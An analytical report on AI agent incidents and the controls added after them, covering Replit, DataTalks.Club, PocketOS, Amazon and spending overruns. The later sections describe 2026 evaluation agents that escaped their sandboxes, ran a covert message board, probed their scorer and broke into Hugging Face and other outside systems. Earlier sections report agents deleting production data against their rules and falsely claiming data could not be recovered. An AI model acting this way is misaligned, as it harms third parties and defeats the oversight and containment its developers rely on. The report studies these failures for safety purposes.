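# How controls on AI agents grow out of small incidents, and which severe failures they miss

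## Agents, their controls, and the question about rare failures

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and acts on the results. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of agents that write software and run commands on a computer, handle their user's email, or can sign transfers of cryptocurrency. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent more loosely as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Under either definition, a mistake can do damage before anyone has read what the model wrote.

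A deployment control is anything outside a model's training that limits, checks, stops or reverses what an agent does in use. Organisations that use agents often add a control in response to a minor incident, such as an agent overspending a budget, deleting a table or leaking a password. It is far from clear whether controls that accumulate this way also protect against rare, severe failures. Older industries have faced an equivalent question since the 1930s.

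### Why the model is only part of a failure

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) write in *The Agent Incident Registry*, a public catalogue of 487 agent-related events, that "agent failures are system failures." Failures arise from the model's behaviour combined with the credentials it holds (the keys and passwords that open other systems), the tools it can call, the untrusted text it reads and the authority someone has given it. News reports of a deleted database, such as the one that Replit's coding agent wiped in July 2025, usually include little beyond what was lost. Wang and colleagues point out that a careless model, too much authority or a misunderstood task could each cause the same deletion, and that each needs a different fix.

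How much damage a failure does also depends heavily on the agent's surroundings. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand warn in their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), that lapses in managing an agent's privileges can change the impact of a bug "from minor to catastrophic".

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent: its training, its standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as a vague request or a web page containing hostile instructions. Cognitive errors are the agent's visible mistakes leading up to the incident, when it overlooks something, misreads it, chooses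 badly or carries out an action incorrectly. The term doesn't imply a human-like mind. An incident usually has causes in more than one group.

Testing before release cannot cover every combination of tools, data sources and other agents, because agents put these together while they run. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) observes that the conditions behind an incident may therefore never have existed during testing. That is a good reason to learn from incidents, but also to doubt that past incidents contain everything worth learning.

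### The main deployment controls

- A spending or step cap halts the agent once it has used a set amount of money or taken a set number of actions.
- A scoped credential opens only the systems and operations that the task requires.
- Separation of test and production keeps the copy of a system that developers experiment on apart from the live one that customers use.
- A sandbox is an isolated environment that keeps the agent's commands away from other files, machines and networks.
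- A permission prompt asks a person to approve one action before it runs.
- A permission classifier is a model that makes that decision in the person's place.
- Monitoring records what the agent does and raises an alarm, or pauses the agent, when something looks wrong.
- Backups and undo functions restore what the agent has changed or deleted.

The first four controls work regardless of what the agent is trying to do, as long as someone has set them up correctly. Setting them up takes effort. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of the permission classifier in its coding agent, reports that every new capability in a sandbox needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. Prompts and classifiers are more flexible, but they depend on a judgment about each action. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions,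 but it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone dangerously beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using several overlapping layers of control because of error rates like these.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

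An incident is an event in which an agent's action harmed a real party. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either by luck or because a control worked. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Wang and colleagues give the example of a test suite that shares the production database, which does no harm until somebody runs the tests.

Definitions of "incident" vary. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. Its hazards include events as well as conditions, so a near miss would probably count as one. Kumar and colleagues make a related distinction between realized harm, which happened to a real party, and demonstrated harm, which someone has only shown to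 be possible. Their example of demonstrated harm is a 2025 demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, though nobody documented a harmed customer.

A severe failure is an incident whose harm is largely irreversible and reaches a whole organisation or people outside it. Both conditions are necessary because an agent can irreversibly destroy a scratch file of no importance, and an hour's outage can affect every customer without doing lasting harm.

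There are two broad ways to choose controls. One is incident-driven design, which picks controls that would have stopped the failures already seen. *AgentGuard* (2026) is a nearly pure example. It condensed 461 recorded failures of coding agents, all from test tasks with a deliberately planted problem, into 15 guardrails. Anthropic's classifier is only partly incident-driven. The company listed four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest mistakes, hostile instructions planted in what the agent reads, and a model that pursues a goal of its own. It then tuned the classifier to the first two because it had specific examples of them. That choice is sensible, and blocking a dangerous action works whatever the reason behind it, but the tuning was still based on failures already recorded.

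In hazard-driven design, designers work out in advance which losses are possible and how they could arise, then choose controls for them, whether or not any have occurred. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend one such method, System Theoretic Process Analysis, which analysts can apply to a system before it is built.

### From incident to control, and what drops out

Suppose a company has an agent that fills in supplier records by querying a paid data service through its API, the interface that programs use. One night the service returns garbled answers. The agent repeats its queries until morning, and the company owes $4,000 instead of the usual $40. Its engineers then cap the agent's spending at $100 a day. Here an event led to detection, a report, a diagnosis and a fix, but the process could have failed at any of these steps.

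This failure was easy to detect because the data service sent a bill. An agent that had quietly copied the supplier records to the wrong place would have produced no bill, and perhaps no other symptom. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports break-ins by the company's models that dated back as far as April. The company found them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, and the two victims it could reach had not noticed. Incident records therefore over-represent failures that cost money immediately or break something people use.

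Then somebody has to record the event in a ticket or a postmortem, which is a written account of a failure, its causes and the changes made afterwards. If an engineer had spotted the loop at nine in the evening and stopped it at $60, there would probably be no ticket. Such near misses far outnumber harmful events. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from healthcare that they occur up to 300 times as often, and a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% did major harm. People keep quiet mainly because they fear reprisals or damage to their reputation. Companies also have legal and competitive worries, and may see little use in reporting. Only 23 of 800 American railroad companies joined a confidential scheme for reporting close calls, even though NASA, which does not regulate them, ran it.

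The diagnosis can be too narrow. "The agent got stuck in a loop" is true of the $4,000 night, but it leaves out that the agent ran unattended for ten hours, kept acting on answers that made no sense, and held an administrator's key because that was the one available. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents*, an article on the ideas of the accident researcher Nancy Leveson, describes an earlier example of a narrow diagnosis. About 16,000 American railroad workers died coupling trains by hand in one seven-year period of the late nineteenth century, and managers blamed worker error. The death rate fell after the government banned the practice.

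Investigators often lack the evidence to explain why an agent failed. Ezell and colleagues reviewed the public accounts of EchoLeak, the Copilot email flaw, and could not tell whether the assistant had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had distinguished them and complied anyway. To find out, they would need activity logs and records of the model's reasoning, which the developer normally holds.

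A fix may also work only for the case that prompted it. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) automate this step in *AIR*, a response framework unrelated to the Agent Incident Registry. After an incident, their system contains the damage, helps the agent recover, and writes a rule to block similar incidents. The rule's usefulness depends largely on how wide a range of incidents it covers. Wang and colleagues found that checks which match the text of an action were weaker than other defences, because reworded attacks still caused part of the harm.

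The budget cap in the example is a fairly good fix in this respect, because it covers every runaway loop on the paid account, including loops with causes nobody has thought of. But it doesn't stop actions that cost nothing, such as deleting the whole supplier table or repeatedly calling an unmetered internal system. It also leaves the administrator's key working. The cap might add a small hazard if it stops the agent halfway through an update.

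After the fix, usually nothing goes wrong for a while, and people relax. The cap interrupts a legitimate job at the end of the month, so someone raises it to $500 and later to $5,000. Sometimes the control stays in place but people pay less attention to it. Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and later put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe the same habit at Cursor, another maker of coding tools, where people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

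A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, since most requests are probably routine. Loosening a control is also sometimes reasonable. For example, Anthropic made the classifier the default in place of manual prompts after the classifier matched or beat manual review on every measure Anthropic tested. Loosening a control is worrying when the only argument for it is that no disaster has followed so far. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process normalization of deviance.

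### Two hypotheses about severe failures

A blind spot is a class of failure that a method of choosing controls tends to leave uncovered, rather than one it misses by chance. Severe failures are a blind spot of incident-driven design if small incidents do not reveal their causes, or if people discount the causes that small incidents do reveal.

An invented scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners shows how the causes could stay hidden. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, contracts and email, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate throughout. Each part may have worked acceptably until then, so there may have been no earlier, smaller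 loss to investigate. The $4,000 bill shows how a cause can be noticed but discounted. An engineer notes the administrator's key in the ticket, but the ticket is closed once the cap is in place.

The opposing view is that small and severe failures share their causes, so fixing the small ones also prevents the severe ones. Safety researchers call a version of this the common cause hypothesis. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, traces it to H. W. Heinrich's work of 1931 and calls it an essential assumption behind the reporting of near misses. The hypothesis has much in its favor. The $4,000 bill incident already had most of what a catastrophe would need: an agent that carried on when its inputs made no sense, a key that gave too much access, and no one monitoring it. The agent ran up a bill rather than deleting the customer database because of the tool it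 happened to be using. A company that replaces the key and adds an alarm would therefore also prevent such a deletion.

Small failures are also plentiful, so engineers can learn from them regularly, whereas an organisation that waits for severe failures learns slowly and only after serious harm. Wei and Heim cite earlier safety research for the claim that reducing near misses can also reduce harmful events. Incident repositories don't record the disasters that earlier fixes prevented, so a list of severe failures will always make incident-driven design look worse than it is.

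Testing any of this requires a rule for when two failures share a cause. A loose enough description ("the agent acted without checking") makes all failures alike, and a tight enough one makes each failure unique. A workable rule is that two failures share a cause if removing one condition, with a control that engineers could have built, would have stopped both. By that rule, the administrator's key is a shared cause of the overspend and a deletion made with that key, while the missing cap is a cause of only the overspend.

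The hypotheses predict different things. If severe failures have hidden causes, a search through an organisation's earlier small incidents should not find those causes, however good the diagnosis. If people discount the causes, the search should find them, along with a narrow fix or a loosened control. If the common cause hypothesis is right, the search should again find the causes, and organisations that removed them should suffer fewer severe failures than those that did not. Which hypothesis is right may well differ between kinds of failure, such as accidental deletions and deliberate attacks. This matters in practice because better reporting and broader diagnosis help where causes are shared or discounted, but do very little where the small incidents never contained the cause.

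## Published case reports: what companies changed after small agent failures

A few organisations have published enough about an agent failure for outsiders to follow it from the event to the fix. Most of these accounts concern coding agents that deleted data. Readers can use them to examine whether a fix removed a cause that other failures share or only stopped the same failure from happening again.

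### Replit, July 2025

Replit offers an agent that writes and runs a customer's app. In July 2025, the agent deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin of the software community SaaStr, although he had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. The agent then incorrectly told him that a rollback to an earlier version was impossible. In a later post, which LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work".

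Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, treated the deletion as a fault in the platform, because an agent working in development should never have been able to change production. According to Fortune (2025), Replit responded by automatically separating the development and production databases, improving its rollback system and adding a planning-only mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code.

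Separating development from production is the strongest of these changes. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database, and for most apps the agent can look at production data only through a read-only copy. An agent therefore can't delete production data by this route, whether it ignores a code freeze, misreads its task or obeys a command hidden in a web page. The planning-only mode helps only if someone remembers to use it. A drawback of rollback is that it affects the whole development environment, including later edits and database changes, according to Replit's own description, quoted in The Stack.

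The design still allows some harm. A read-only copy holds customers' real records, so an agent that can read it and send data elsewhere could leak them. The published app also has to write to the production database, so faulty code from the agent could damage data once somebody publishes it.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post on his newsletter alexeyondata, explains how he lost, for a day, two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores from the course platform.

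On 26 February 2026 Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. He worked through Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what exists. The accident took several steps:

1. The agent advised him to keep the new site apart from the course platform. He combined them anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
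2. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build it again, until he noticed and stopped it.
3. He told the agent to delete the duplicates, and meanwhile fetched the old state file.
4. The agent loaded that file, which listed the entire course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent switched to Terraform's "destroy" command, on the ground that this would be cleaner than deleting items another way. Grigorev found that logical and let it run.

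The command removed the database, the servers and the automatic backups. AWS staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. To get their help quickly, he had bought a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS bill. He wrote that without that copy, the records of older courses would have been permanently lost.

Fortune (2026) gave the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which is accurate but narrow. A company that fixed only that mistake would have moved the state file and changed nothing else. Grigorev moved the file to shared storage, but he also blamed himself for delegating destructive commands, never testing his backups from end to end, and leaving the database so easy to delete. So he also made backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and set up a nightly job that builds a fresh database from the latest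 backup and checks that it answers a query. He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands.

The tested backups are the most general of these fixes, because they help whether an agent, an employee or an intruder deletes the database. Deletion protection is weaker because, as Grigorev points out, anyone can switch it off with an explicit command. The ban on agent commands works only as long as he follows it. Mixing two projects had made the accident possible, but he was still only considering separate AWS accounts for development and production on the new site.

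### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells booking software to car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, says an AI agent deleted the company's production data on Friday, 24 April 2026, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same date. He published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day, about 30 hours after the deletion by his count.

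An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system. When it found a mismatched credential, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single command. Within nine seconds, the command had deleted the production database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules both prohibited the agent from doing such things unasked.

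Accounts of the loss differ mainly because they were written at different times. Crane's newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning his customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars, and he spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for Railway some days later, reported that the company had since recovered all the data from its disaster backups. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. So the lasting harm was disruption, mostly to small firms that had never chosen to use an agent.

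The two men also disagree about the token. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, so every token gave full access. Abdelwahab says that tokens could be limited to one workspace or project, but admits that the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. On either account, the token allowed far more than Crane needed to manage web domains, which was why he had created it. A token limited to the production project might well have allowed the same volume to be deleted, because the limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works rather than which operations it can perform.

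Railway's main fix was to delay deletion. Its dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but deletion commands sent by programs took effect immediately. Both now wait 48 hours, and Railway also delays removing backups. The delay applies to every person or program that uses the command, whatever the reason, but it only helps if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours.

The delay also applies only to what Railway manages. In a later forum thread by docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had lost a business's bookings and financial records to a command run inside the database. The accepted answer was that the PocketOS safeguards didn't apply because the volume was intact. The customer replied that Railway's post had "arguably created the impression that Railway protects against more than it does".

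Railway had learned of the missing delay before Crane's loss. Eleven days earlier, on 13 April, a customer reported using the same command to delete the wrong volume, which held production data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The thread doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the command "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately", and the thread later closed automatically for lack of activity. Railway fixed the problem only after Crane's post drew wide attention. Of the published cases, this is the clearest match for the hypothesis that people discount causes that small incidents reveal. But it is a single case, and Railway may already have been planning the change.

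PocketOS is also a modest security case, because a credential made for one job was used for another, although no outsider stole it. Railway said it would rework how it presents token access. It also recommends that agents connect through its MCP server (MCP is a common standard for linking agents to tools), which issues short-lived tokens for projects the user selects and leaves none on disk. Railway had promoted that option the day before the deletion, so it wasn't a response to it. Crane says the server uses the same permissive authorisation as the old tokens, which is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's description. Customers in sungkhum's thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, welcomed the delay but still wanted narrower tokens.

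### Amazon, December 2025 and March 2026

Amazon's cases are harder to interpret because the company and the press disagree about the causes. In December 2025 an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times cited four people familiar with the matter in reporting that the outage lasted 13 hours and that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon said the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), not AI. It said the outage affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Reuters repeated the newspaper's claim that there were two such outages in December, but Amazon called the report of a second AWS event "entirely false".

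These explanations could both be true. In its published statement, Amazon disputes the cause but does not say that Kiro was uninvolved. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". If the newspaper is right about Kiro, the outage required both an agent that chose a drastic action and a role that allowed it. Amazon chose to address the access, which is probably the more dependable fix, because the same role would have let a person or an ordinary script do the same damage.

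Amazon cited "numerous safeguards" but named only one, mandatory peer review for production access. This requirement applies whatever tool the engineer uses. The Stack observed that Amazon had not said who counts as a peer. A colleague who approves access also may not see what an agent then does with it.

In March 2026, four severe incidents hit Amazon's shopping site in one week, including a six-hour failure of checkout and pricing. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document about them. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and the second omitted the phrase. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn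 from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have.

Accounts of the remedy also differ. Amazon says it dealt with the issue and updated internal guidance, and it denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools. But in internal documents that CNBC obtained, it promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* put the number of affected systems at roughly 335. Such friction would do much more than new guidance about one kind of bad advice, because it would slow bad changes from any source, but it was temporary, pending longer-term safeguards.

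Amazon says it reviews incidents whatever their impact, to fix problems "before their potential impact grows larger". This policy is based on the same idea as the common cause hypothesis. By Amazon's account, the December and March events both involved a human error that had wider effects than it should have, although they happened in separate businesses with separate infrastructure. Outsiders can't tell whether a lesson from one business failed to reach the other or didn't apply there.

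### Runaway spending

The evidence on spending is thinner. It is mostly anecdotes, some of them retold by firms that sell spending controls, and it is often unclear what the company changed afterwards.

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy, describes the largest loss attributed to a single agent. Pogorelec (2026) covered it in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) gives the details in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A financial-services company used an agent to reconcile errors in its ledger. The agent met a corrupted empty value, its formatting tool failed, and it kept trying to force a correction. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls, at roughly $3 each, and disrupted live transactions. Churchill recommends a ceiling that halts the agent, but this is an outsider's advice,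 not the company's own fix. A ceiling would still have let the agent write to the billing databases.

Smaller cases are similar. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that rented five large servers for a job that a machine costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. AWS later cut the bill to $1,894. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a weekend's waste at the billing firm Maxio. The agent's prepaid balance looked like a spending cap, but *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) explains that the balance refilled by charging the chief executive's card another $1,000 each time it ran out, which let the agent keep spending.

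The bigger figures have weaker support. One consultant told Axios that a client had spent half a billion dollars in a month after failing to cap its employees' AI use, and Fortune (2026) repeated the claim in June. An executive at the data company Databricks spoke of customers' mistakes "in the millions" while launching a product to prevent them (Axios, *Databricks rolls out AI spend controls*, 2026).

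Uber is the best-sourced case of a company adding a control after overspending, although the cause was heavy use by staff rather than one runaway agent. The company used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding agent. A spokesperson confirmed the limit in Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The limit applies whatever the cause of the overspending, but an employee who uses three coding agents can still spend $4,500 a month, and it doesn't cover other AI products.

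AI providers offer several kinds of spending caps, which differ in what they can stop. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) warns that OpenAI's spending alerts only notify people, while a separate hard limit makes requests fail. Torii distinguishes budgets for a single agent run, which Anthropic and AWS offer, from the monthly limits at OpenAI and Google. A large company's monthly limit might never trigger during an hour of $50,000 in spending. A per-run budget would trigger if someone had set it in time, but Enterprise DNA notes that users must set Anthropic's when a session starts and can't restore it after removing it.

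### What the fixes have in common, and who pays

At Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, an agent could change production while doing work that didn't require that access. Removing the access would have prevented all three deletions, so it counts as a shared cause. The Cost Explorer incident probably belongs in the same group. These cases support the common cause hypothesis, because three ordinary mishaps showed a condition that could also produce a disaster.

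Replit took away the agent's access, while Railway left access in place and made one kind of deletion reversible. Grigorev stopped the agent from running commands and made sure he could recover if something else went wrong. Amazon required a second person to review access. All of these changes protect against more than an exact repeat of the failure, while moving a state file or correcting guidance after bad wiki advice protects against little else.

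The reach of a fix seems to depend more on which systems the person or company making it controls than on how well anyone understood the failure. Railway can delay the deletion of a volume, but it doesn't control commands inside a customer's database. Grigorev can protect only his own account.

The fixes also focus heavily on recovering data. That makes sense after a deletion, and it would limit the damage from even a very large one. But a backup can't retrieve customer records that an agent has sent to a stranger, and a 48-hour delay does nothing about a payment that has already gone through. Taking away access would help prevent some of these losses, but it inconveniences users more than any other documented fix.

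Different people bear the burden of these fixes. Replit and Railway paid for changes to their own platforms, which protect even customers who have never heard of Lemkin or Crane. Grigorev pays for support and for storing a spare copy of his database, and he spends his own time running commands the agent used to run. Uber's employees work within a tighter budget. Before any of these fixes existed, the failures also affected people who had no say in the matter, such as the rental firms that spent a Saturday reconstructing bookings by hand.

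Crane wanted providers to take more responsibility. He asked for confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, tokens limited to specific operations, backups stored elsewhere, published recovery times, and enforcement outside the model's instructions. Railway partly met these requests. It chose a delay instead of a confirmation, which is arguably better because it doesn't depend on a tired person reading a prompt, but Abdelwahab promised no recovery times.

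Similar failures kept happening elsewhere. Seven months after Replit announced its separation in July 2025, an agent at DataTalks.Club destroyed a production system, including the database and its backups, while cleaning up duplicates. Two months later, the same thing happened at PocketOS, which used a different hosting company. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security vendor Cyera says the clearest pattern in its collection of incidents is coding agents deleting things without being told to. Each earlier fix protected only its own platform or user, so the later incidents don't show that it failed. But a company that chose controls based only on its own incidents would have learned nothing from those at the other two.

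### What case reports cannot show

Case reports seldom cover controls that worked. If the PocketOS agent's token had lacked permission for the command the agent sent, the agent would have reported an error and Crane would have had no incident to write about. Nobody knows how many commands are blocked for each deletion that goes through, so case reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate or compare how well different controls work.

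The selection of cases also depends on publicity. Antjanlaban's lost database drew one reply on a support forum, while Crane's drew international coverage. In all three well-known deletions the data was recovered, twice from copies the owner hadn't known about or couldn't reach. Without those copies, the same actions would have brought each company much closer to a severe failure.

Almost everyone who tells these stories has a stake in them. Crane was considering legal action, Railway was defending its product, and Amazon sells the agent that the newspaper blamed. The agents' own explanations are also unreliable. The PocketOS agent produced a "confession" in which it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but Replit's agent was just as definite when it wrongly told Lemkin that his data could not be recovered. Researchers later rebuilt the Replit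 case as an experiment in which they could vary one condition at a time, which no case report allows.

The cases with a documented change compare as follows.

| Event | Loss | Diagnosis | Control added | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025: deletion of production data during a code freeze | Data recovered by rollback | Agent in development could change production | Separate databases, better rollback, planning-only mode | Any direct write by the agent to production | Leaks of readable data; faulty code after publication |
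| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025: outage, reportedly after Kiro deleted an environment | 13 hours of one service in one region, per the press | Amazon: misconfigured role | Mandatory peer review for production access | People and agents alike | The agent's actions once it has access |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026: Terraform "destroy" on the live platform | 24 hours offline; higher AWS bill | Delegated commands, untested backups, easy deletion | Independent tested backups, deletion protection, no agent commands | Most ways of losing the database | Protection that a command can switch off; reliance on one person's discipline |
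| Amazon shop, March 2026: one outage after bad advice from an AI tool | Not itemised for this outage | Amazon: user error that spread too far | New guidance; reported 90-day friction | Guidance: similar advice. Friction: any change to critical systems | Changes after the 90 days |
| PocketOS, April 2026: deletion of database and backups in nine seconds | Days of disruption; data recovered | Over-broad token; instant deletion | 48-hour delay for volumes and backups | Any caller of that command | Commands inside the database; broad tokens already in use |
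| Uber, 2026: annual AI budget gone in four months | Budget overrun | Uncapped use by staff | $1,500 per employee, per tool, per month | Any overspending on coding agents | Use of several tools; harm that costs nothing |

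## The 2026 evaluation incidents: severe failures that existing controls did not stop

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. The harm from these break-ins is harder to reverse than the data losses at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, which all got their data back, because nobody can take back private data that an agent has copied. The incidents meet both conditions for a severe failure, though the known damage was modest. OpenAI says its agents obtained limited private data from the main victim, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In the case that Anthropic first judged most serious, the agent accessed several hundred rows of a company's production data.

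All of this happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer asks a model to attack a practice target to learn what it can do and which safeguards it needs before release. Developers turn off the safeguards that would normally block such attacks, because they would hide the model's ability. Safety then depends almost entirely on containment, meaning the sandbox and the limits on the model's network access.

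Both companies have published timelines, extracts from the agents' reasoning and tests of which controls would have worked. Outsiders can therefore look for the causes of these failures in the months before them, which they could not do with Amazon's outages.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Their sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could fetch software from an OpenAI-hosted package service that could reach the internet.

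OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and many of those may be impossible. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. Some exploited flaws in the package service to get onto the internet, and they also used the service as a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% were ones the models had never solved. The agents then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They also attacked OpenAI's own research network, where they had administrator access to one cluster by 19 July.

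OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that roughly 1,200 agents used the board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they had concluded that it would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check transcripts for cheating, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

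The researchers had six days on site and more material than they could read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. The broad counts are probably sound, but the detailed account of motives deserves some caution.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI discovered its own involvement four days later, while investigating an alert about its internal systems.

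### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI had controls that would have helped, but it had built them for other settings. Its monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before acting, in many training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. Customers' agents also run with standing instructions and a second model that reviews risky actions. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that its standard product setup could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

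Earlier signs had also reached the company. OpenAI sets out the sequence in its technical report:

- **8 May.** During training, an agent whose task depended on files it couldn't open tried to reach the internet through the package service. It failed.
- **12 May.** Another agent left a note on the service asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed.
- **26 May.** Agents reached the internet through the service. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission.
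- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the service as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **4–6 July.** The agents' traffic knocked the service out, and responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. Engineers rebuilt it, removed a shared credential and blocked the flaw the agents had used.
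- **7 July.** Cybersecurity evaluations resumed.
- **8 July.** Agents reached the internet by a different route, less than 48 hours after the rebuilt service had come online. They then set up a new message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI agrees that some early signals should have prompted a faster response, but says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The June responders did know about the board, but that information had not reached the people who decided whether to restart.

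So the causes of the severe incident do appear in earlier ones, as both the common cause hypothesis and the discounting hypothesis predict. The July repair was also narrow, as the discounting hypothesis predicts. It closed the route the agents had used but did not change the impossible tasks, the shared service or the unmonitored evaluations. A narrow fix after an accidental deletion might hold for years, since the next accident has to happen by chance, but these agents were searching for another way out and found one in two days.

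The early incidents may also have made the later one more likely. OpenAI had trained the main model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and so strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. The message board and the route to the internet were available during part of that training. Some of the cheating earned rewards, and OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorised communication increased over one of the training runs. It thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July. If so, failing to correct a near miss in training leaves its cause in place and also lets the next model learn from it.

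OpenAI could evidently act on mild incidents when they occurred in ordinary use of a model. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on the day the company connected its agents to Hugging Face, concerns a model that staff had been using internally for long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed, paused access and built new tests from them.

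### Four break-ins from Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own evaluations. It eventually found four incidents, all in exercises built by one outside partner, Irregular. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag", from a fictional target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available, so the models did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet.

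- In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.
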